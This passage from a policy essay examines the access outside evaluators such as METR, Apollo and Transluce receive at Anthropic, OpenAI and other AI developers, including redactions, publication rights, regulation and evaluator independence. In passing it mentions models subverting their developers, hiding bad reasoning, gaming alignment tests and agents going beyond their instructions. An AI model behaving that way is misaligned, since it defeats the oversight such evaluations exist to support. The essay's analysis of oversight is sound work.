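| Right to describe limits | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo may explain its conditions. Transluce will also list the requests OpenAI declined |

Anthropic agreed to the broad standard of showing METR nearly as much as its own risk team sees, while OpenAI mostly agreed to lists of what evaluators could access. OpenAI's lists are easier for an outsider to check, because checking Anthropic's promise requires knowing what its risk team can see. But an evaluator working from a list has to ask permission to follow up on anything suspicious just outside it.

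Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR gets much of what its October proposals call for, including checkpoints, transcripts from training and records from OpenAI's monitors. It can also set its own priorities and run its own experiments. But the first phase covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. METR can't rule out trouble in other runs by examining this one, though it may be the run most worth studying. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

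Publication terms have improved a good deal at both companies. In 2025 OpenAI had to approve what outside testers published and treated their contract terms as confidential, so a tester might have been unable to explain what it had agreed to. Apollo Research now has the right to describe its conditions in public, which it considers essential to the pilot.

Anthropic's older terms were strict too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. The review came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, but Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before the announcement, and they worked only from its internal report. A developer with a veto can keep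 the public from ever learning that a review exists, whereas readers can see that something was redacted, provided that the evaluator may point to the gap.

OpenAI lets Transluce study at least one internal-only model but publish results only on released ones. This restriction is serious because the main argument for putting evaluators inside a company is that models can do harm before release, and Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds about the models for which this access is most needed. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which provides some protection if the committee is willing to act on them.

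Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI if an employee makes a careless remark. But it may also keep a researcher's candid account of a rushed decision from the public, since such a decision may leave no record that Apollo could use to confirm it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

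Goodfire's researchers will instead study model internals to help monitor and debug training. Their main audience is OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will get less from it because its purpose is to help OpenAI rather than to inform them.

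### Most of the best evidence, redacted

Under the Anthropic arrangement, METR published its view on 5 November of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

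METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

An earlier review on a closely related subject shows what readers lost. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the evidence in the company's report alone, but other evidence,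 including its own tests, persuaded it.

Readers of that review could follow the argument and decide whether METR was being too harsh about a survey. Readers of the November assessment had to take much more on trust. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about how to put it together. Outside experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they could not see it.

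Anthropic's reason is believable, since a rival would want evidence about which parts of research a company has automated, and how well. But the same evidence could embarrass a company that had played down how fast its models were improving, so redacting it to keep it from rivals would also spare the company that embarrassment. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic's right to redact covered any non-public information. Whatever the motive, redaction on this scale limits the damage a finding can do to a developer, which makes granting access weaker evidence of the developer's commitment.

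Even so, METR saw the evidence, which it could not have done from outside, and could tell the public how much was missing. Under the terms of the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had to mention redactions only when it judged them important enough. Under an agreement with a veto, readers might not have seen any assessment.

### "One part of one model's training"

OpenAI and Apollo disagreed over the scope of OpenAI's pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

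The two organisations described something wider when they announced the pilot. Apollo said its six evaluators would examine training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, computing power and conversations with researchers. Words such as "selected" and "relevant" are vague enough that OpenAI could give Apollo every kind of material on that list from only one part of one model's training and believe it was keeping its word.

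The dispute matters because Apollo set out to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer, that strong tests didn't bring out such behaviour, that models hadn't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could look for bad incentives in the part of training it saw, but could say little about how other models behaved while OpenAI's staff were using them. Researchers at Nightingale, another critic of the terms, warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding.

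Apollo also knew before December that the terms were limited. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had earlier said they didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It went ahead anyway, perhaps because limited access to OpenAI was better than none. It kept the right to report which questions it couldn't assess, so its public reports can at least show where its access ended if OpenAI doesn't widen the scope.

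Whatever Apollo's actual scope, the November agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". Transluce said in its announcement that the access it received was not comparable to that. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary pact of September 2026, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is easier to satisfy. According to Anthropic, companies promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI has now partnered with four.

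Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger promise, but he hoped the pilot would be a step toward keeping it. There is some support for that hope, since OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to follow the pilot with a broader and deeper assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. If that assessment is again limited to a few models for a few weeks, the hopeful view will be much harder to defend.

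### Why developers set limits, and what critics reply

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. It sees inside evaluators as a way around this, since they can examine the unpublished material and share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

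OpenAI gave similar reasons in 2025 for reviewing what outside testers publish, and added that it wanted to check their work for factual accuracy. It also said that sensitive access needs strict security. Its agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI screen the evaluators for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

The risk that an evaluator will carry know-how between rivals is also greater at this level, since METR has a team at Anthropic and an agreement to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This gives a developer good reason to insist on confidentiality, and perhaps on separate teams, but less reason to restrict what a team may see inside one company.

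Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the public can't simply rely on evaluators' conclusions, because the science of loss-of-control risk is too young. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to do well on such tests. In her view, people can't develop standards for this kind of work if they have to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

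Her objection has some force for the November assessment, where METR and Anthropic were themselves unsure how to interpret the evidence. It is a weaker argument for publishing everything, since some of the evidence could help other developers move faster. A company could instead let a second evaluator, with no ties to the first, examine the redacted material and publish its own conclusion, so that readers would at least learn whether the two evaluators agreed.

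Gyges criticises METR's role at Anthropic more harshly, arguing that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

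The charge that these evaluators lack independence is partly right. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. Friendships are harder to rule out, because the people who know enough to do this work often know each other. Anthropic's list of what evaluators need includes both expertise and independence, which may be hard to find together.

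Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Amodei compared inside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A bank can't dismiss a troublesome supervisor, but Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement. Short of that, a company can answer questions slowly or redact heavily. METR admitted that its need for good relations affected the *Frontier Risk Report*, and six people who work in a company's offices every day may feel that pressure more strongly.

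A developer can give evaluators full access and still ignore their findings. Apollo Research warned in September that evaluations done inside a company may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

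Transluce negotiated a partial remedy for some of these problems. It may ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI can still refuse, but readers will see each refusal and can weigh OpenAI's reasons for it.

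## Which levels separate committed developers from uncommitted ones

Granting a level of access separates committed developers from uncommitted ones only if a committed developer can tolerate what it stands to lose and an uncommitted one stands to lose much more. The judgments below therefore depend mostly on how much each level exposes a developer.

The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

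| Access | Common cost | Difference in exposure | Developers known to grant it | Does it separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying before release | Low | Small | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | No |
| Filters off, or a helpful-only model | Medium | Medium | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Weakly |
| Unfiltered fine-tuning | Medium | Large | No clear public case with a closed model | It probably would |
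| Raw reasoning traces | Low | Unclear | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | No |
| Activations, through a controlled interface | Medium | Medium | OpenAI, to Goodfire | Possibly, if the findings reach the public |
| A copy of the weights | High | Large | No known case with a closed frontier model | No |
| Four weeks with the release version | Low with a long lead, high in a close race | Medium | xAI, by its own account; perhaps OpenAI, for GPT-5 | Only when the developer can afford the delay |
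| Checkpoints and training records | Medium | Large | OpenAI, in part; Anthropic, by pledge | Probably |
| Work inside the company | High | Large | Anthropic; OpenAI, in part | Only if the developer can't bury the findings |

Letting evaluators query a model puts little burden on the developer and exposes little that customers won't soon find. Letting them test it without safeguards is a moderate burden because the testing has to be contained, and the results mainly hurt a developer that has called its model harmless.

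Fine-tuning access needs the same containment, and its exposure gap is large because it can disprove claims that a developer checked only with prompts. But if no developer grants this access, it doesn't yet separate committed developers from uncommitted ones. The burden may be too great even for committed developers, or evaluators may rarely have asked for the access.

Sharing reasoning traces puts little burden on a developer, but one that trained its model to hide bad reasoning may have less to fear from sharing them than a committed developer does. Giving access to activations through a controlled interface is a moderate burden, and it exposes uncommitted developers only moderately more than committed ones because current tools often miss hidden behaviour. Goodfire's work exposes OpenAI even less, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. The risk of theft is enough to make both types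 of developer refuse to hand over a copy of the weights.

A developer can't easily disown results from the version it releases, but whether a committed developer can spend a month testing that version depends on its rivals. Sharing training records or letting evaluators work inside the company exposes an uncommitted developer much more than a committed one, because evaluators can see how staff responded to warning signs as well as what the model did. Hosting evaluators costs more than supplying records, since it takes equipment and many hours of employees' time.

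Deeper access alone separates committed developers from uncommitted ones less than giving up control over publication does. In the earlier worked example, moving from black-box to deep access while keeping that control added 3.4 to the committed developer's cost and 4.4 to the uncommitted developer's. Giving up control added another 1.6 and 9.6, respectively. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Deeper access means more work for every developer, while letting evaluators publish takes no engineering and mostly hurts a developer with something to hide.

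The rating for work inside the company therefore depends on what developers may redact. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on METR's new access, Anthropic said it could require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. These terms are hard to reconcile with METR's November assessment, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though separate terms may have governed that assessment. If redactions in later reports stay within the narrow categories, METR's access will be much better evidence of Anthropic's commitment.

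### What each developer has documented

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in late 2025, relying partly on the developers' own survey answers. The table combines that comparison with system cards and with what developers and evaluators documented in 2026. "Unknown" means only that there is no clear public record.

| Developer | Deepest access described for 2025 | Longest known period | Control over publication in 2025 | Documented in 2026 |
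|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early snapshots of models, and prototypes of safeguards for government testers | 8 days | Company review and possible redaction | Internal models and raw traces for METR, then six METR staff inside the company |
| OpenAI | A helpful-only or base model, early checkpoints and launch candidates | 2 to 3 weeks | OpenAI's approval for work done before release | Internal models and raw traces for METR, then agreements with four assessors |
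| Google | Querying with the filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Google wrote the reports | Internal models and raw traces for METR; a small model in an enclave |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Internal models and raw traces for METR |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | A helpful-only or base model | More than 5 weeks | Company review and possible redaction | Unknown |
| Z.ai | A helpful-only or base model, with no limit on requests | Unknown | None after release | Unknown |
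| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Judged only by these answers for 2025, xAI and Z.ai gave evaluators more access than Anthropic or Google did. xAI also said that it released the same version its evaluators had tested last, which few developers can say. If access reliably measured commitment, these two companies would deserve more credit for safety than they usually get.

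That ranking is open to doubt. xAI didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them what access they received. Z.ai named one, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a powerful government ministry and looked at "general safety issues". The survey also grouped helpful-only models with base models. Base models haven't been trained to refuse requests, but they haven't been trained to follow instructions either, so they can be a poor guide to what a finished assistant would do.

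OpenAI's answers are easier to check. The institute lists nine outside testers of GPT-5, and METR published its own full report. One of the nine was a team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, so fewer than nine were fully independent. OpenAI also told the institute that the outside tests ended after OpenAI staff were already using the model widely, while xAI and Z.ai said theirs ended before wide internal use.

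A blank entry doesn't show that a developer refused access. The institute found nothing on outside testing of Llama 4, but within months Meta had joined METR's risk assessment. DeepSeek and Alibaba may also have undisclosed arrangements, especially with Chinese government bodies.

Anthropic and OpenAI look best in the 2026 column, but the column also depends on where METR works and what it publishes. METR's *Updates* lists six assessments of Anthropic's models, monitoring or risk reports between March and November 2026, and two of OpenAI's. The six assessments show that Anthropic was willing to be examined often, but they are weaker evidence that it was willing to be embarrassed, because it held a veto over at least one of them and a vetoed review would never appear on the list.

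One of the six, the critical review from May, embarrassed Anthropic. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as they had discussed, and METR released both versions of its own review and explained how they differed. A developer that cared only about its image would have had little reason to let outsiders see both versions.

### Other reasons to grant or refuse access

Money could explain some of the pattern, because a rich developer can more easily spare engineers and computing power for evaluators. But it fits the 2025 record badly, since Google was far richer than Z.ai and described shallower access. Money may matter more for hosting evaluators inside the company, which a small developer could find hard to staff. Terms that cost no money help separate commitment from wealth. Even a poor developer can let evaluators publish freely. If a rich developer pays to host evaluators but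 insists on approving their reports, it keeps the protection an uncommitted developer would most want.

**Weak security** gives a developer an honest reason to refuse. If it can't protect its own servers, opening them to outsiders could help a thief. Such a developer could still offer on-site work on machines with no outside connection, or begin with a small model in an enclave. If it refuses those too, security explains little of the refusal. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, document rooms, and records of what each visitor opened, all of which other industries already use. A committed developer should also be able to say when it will fix the weakness. If it had promised strong security, citing weak security as a reason to refuse is evidence that it hasn't kept that promise.

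**Open weights** complicate the comparison further. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta have all published the weights of leading models, which lets anyone fine-tune them and study their activations. Judged only by depth of technical access, these companies would rank above every developer of closed models. But companies publish weights to attract users, to weaken rivals that charge for access and to get free improvements from outside programmers. Losing secrecy is part of their business plan, so they don't face the serious drawback that stops other developers from handing over a copy. Z.ai also gave up very little by letting evaluators publish freely after release, because anyone could download GLM-4.6 and publish whatever they found.

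Publishing a model's weights doesn't give evaluators its training data, its earlier checkpoints or access before release, when a warning could still change the developer's decision. A developer of open models that also gives evaluators these does more than its business requires. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, which METR reviewed before the weights came out, is closer to this kind of sharing than publishing the weights was.

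The desire to influence customers and regulators may be the hardest motive to separate from commitment. Hersey interpreted developers' voluntary work with government testers in 2025 as part of an attempt to avoid strict American and British rules. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, point out that the companies that sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations. The same evaluation can serve as marketing, a form of governance, and an argument for or against regulation.

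The timing of the 2026 pledges fits this explanation. Сизов notes that cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that by 18 September, industry and policy specialists were trying to work out how to regulate AI in a way that people would trust. Amodei and Altman made their pledges that month. They may have been sincere, but a company that wanted only to calm regulators also had reason to make the same pledge.

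Political pressure can make a developer's decision to admit evaluators to its offices weaker evidence of commitment. Suppose 80% of committed developers would admit them, and only 20% of uncommitted ones would without pressure. An observer who starts at even odds that a developer is committed should move to 80% on learning that it has admitted evaluators. If pressure raises the share of uncommitted developers who admit them from 20% to 60%, the observer should move only to 57%.

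One way to tell the motives apart is to see whether a developer keeps granting access after the pressure eases. A developer that granted access to avoid a law has less reason to continue once the law is no longer a threat. Support for mandatory access is weaker evidence of commitment than it seems, because a large company may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

A developer's response to adverse findings is probably even better evidence of its commitment. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports and 1,120 findings about frontier models. It classified 211 findings as adverse and 179 of those as significant risks. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction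 on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one led to binding action.

The researchers counted a response only if the company had documented it and credited the finding. Companies often fix things quietly, so the 86% isn't the share of problems they ignored. A developer may also have already known about a problem, or have disagreed for good reasons that it never published. Even so, with so few documented responses, outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer made use of its evaluators' findings.

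The reports came from universities and government institutes as well as evaluation organisations, and universities could test public models without an invitation. It would help to know whether developers respond more often to evaluators they invited. If a developer grants deep access and then fixes no more problems than before, it probably wanted the evaluators mainly for show. If it fixes more and credits the evaluators, wealth and public relations become less convincing as complete explanations. The clearest test would be whether the developer invites the same evaluator back on the same terms after a damaging report.

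### What rules do to the signal

When a rule compels developers to grant a certain level of access, granting it shows only that they obey the rule. Commitment can show only in what they offer beyond that level. Suppose, in the worked example, that a law requires deep access but lets developers control publication. Both committed and uncommitted developers comply. Giving up control as well adds a burden of 1.6 for a committed developer and 9.6 for an uncommitted one. If the extra reputation is worth 5, only the committed developer gives up control.

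Existing rules demand much less.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it says about outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Developers that sign it | They must have independent evaluators assess models for systemic risk, with adequate access, information, time and resources |
| AEF-1 | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Evaluators need enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing |
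| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | They must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and how far evaluators were involved with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same approach, based on published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed it | They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators |

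The EU code goes furthest, listing activations, gradients, raw reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards among its examples of adequate access. But signatories can skip outside evaluation if their model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. An uncommitted developer could use either exception, and outsiders would need to see how it searched for evaluators to judge whether its efforts were reasonable.

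The code also leaves open how much access is "appropriate". The word can refer to best practice (AL1 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme), the state of the art (AL2) or more innovative methods (AL3). If AL1 is enough to comply, a developer that lets evaluators fine-tune its model has gone beyond the requirement. But once several developers allow fine-tuning, it becomes ordinary practice and a regulator could start to expect it, so it may no longer distinguish a committed developer.

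Signing a voluntary code can also signal commitment, because it limits what a developer can do later. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the law. Meta's refusal is weak evidence about its commitment to safety, because the code also covers copyright and transparency, and Meta later let METR examine its internal models.

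The two state laws let developers turn evaluators away. That makes them weaker as safety rules, but it means that granting access is still evidence of a developer's commitment. Under SB 53, a developer that uses no outside evaluators must disclose that publicly, and it faces penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This partly solves the problem of developers staying silent about outside testing, because people who would never have thought to ask can compare what developers report, and journalists can do it for them.

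Because of the White House Accord, hiring an auditor will soon no longer distinguish committed developers from uncommitted ones. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire one by the end of the month. The Accord is voluntary, but missing a public deadline set by the White House would attract attention, so even an uncommitted signatory has good reason to hire someone. Whom they hire, what those auditors can see and who controls the auditors' reports will still distinguish the six. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that OpenAI's four agreements satisfy the Accord but not Altman's pledge. If so, the Accord leaves companies a good deal of choice on these points.

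Anthropic and OpenAI made their agreements before the December deadline was public, and Amodei's and Altman's pledges came before the Accord. Both companies deserve some credit for moving early, though they would deserve more if Washington hadn't already been discussing rules at the time.

### The critics and the evaluators

Less than two weeks after Altman's pledge, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addressed how to ensure that the promised access produces useful results. Access alone is not evidence about risk, since a team can spend months in a company's offices and learn nothing that would change anyone's assessment. But granting access can still be evidence about the developer, if an uncommitted developer would have refused the terms.

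Cotra points out that companies seldom make structured, standard safety claims that an evaluator could cleanly verify or disprove. This makes it harder to find terms that meet the separating condition, because an uncommitted developer that has promised only to take safety seriously can grant deep access with little fear. Almost nothing an evaluator finds will show that it broke its word. If a developer states exactly what its monitors cover and how often they fail, evaluators can show when those claims are false.

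Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Anthropic employs thousands of people, while METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction of those work directly on evaluating models. Gyges also estimates that the free tokens METR accepts from AI companies are worth millions of dollars. METR says it uses tokens from its partners for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

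Gyges also traces an indirect link between METR's funding and Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, an American research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

These ties affect what access shows about a developer's commitment, even if nobody at METR ever softens a finding. Developers decide whom to admit, and an uncommitted one would look for an evaluator it expected to be gentle. If Anthropic expected that of METR, it risked less than the depth of access suggests. The record only partly supports this suspicion. METR has acknowledged that it needs good relations with companies, but it also published criticisms of Anthropic's evidence and monitoring, which a captured evaluator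 would have been unlikely to do.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Some criticism is more about politics than money. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has brought a lot of money and many people into AI safety.

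METR's best answer is that it discloses its ties and doesn't claim a regulator's powers. It describes its job as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, a more modest role than the bank supervisor's in Amodei's comparison. Its new funding should let it hire, though not on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators with different backers and social circles would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly judge, as long as each can publish without the others' agreement.

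Apollo Research (2026) would answer some of the critics with more access, including to models' internals. That would help with the science, but it wouldn't give evaluators any authority. Gyges wants Anthropic to sign a contract that gives a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. This would be a stronger signal than the current arrangement because Anthropic couldn't end the audit when it disliked the findings. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which METR could do without anyone's permission.

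Brundage, who later founded AVERI, fears that both governments and companies will cut corners if they get no credible signals from their rivals. He wrote that no pre-release testing had come close to showing that a developer posed no serious danger to others. He considers the problem urgent but possibly solvable, because rivals have solved versions of it before. In the Joint Verification Experiment, for example, American and Soviet scientists worked together to find out whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear tests.

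He proposes that developers share information in stages, each going a little further as the others do. He also wants an international system of rewards for people who report false claims of safety, modelled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud. An employee who knew that the company had shown its auditors the wrong model could then collect a large sum for reporting it. That would make an uncommitted developer much more likely to be caught, while adding almost no burden for a committed developer that gives honest access.
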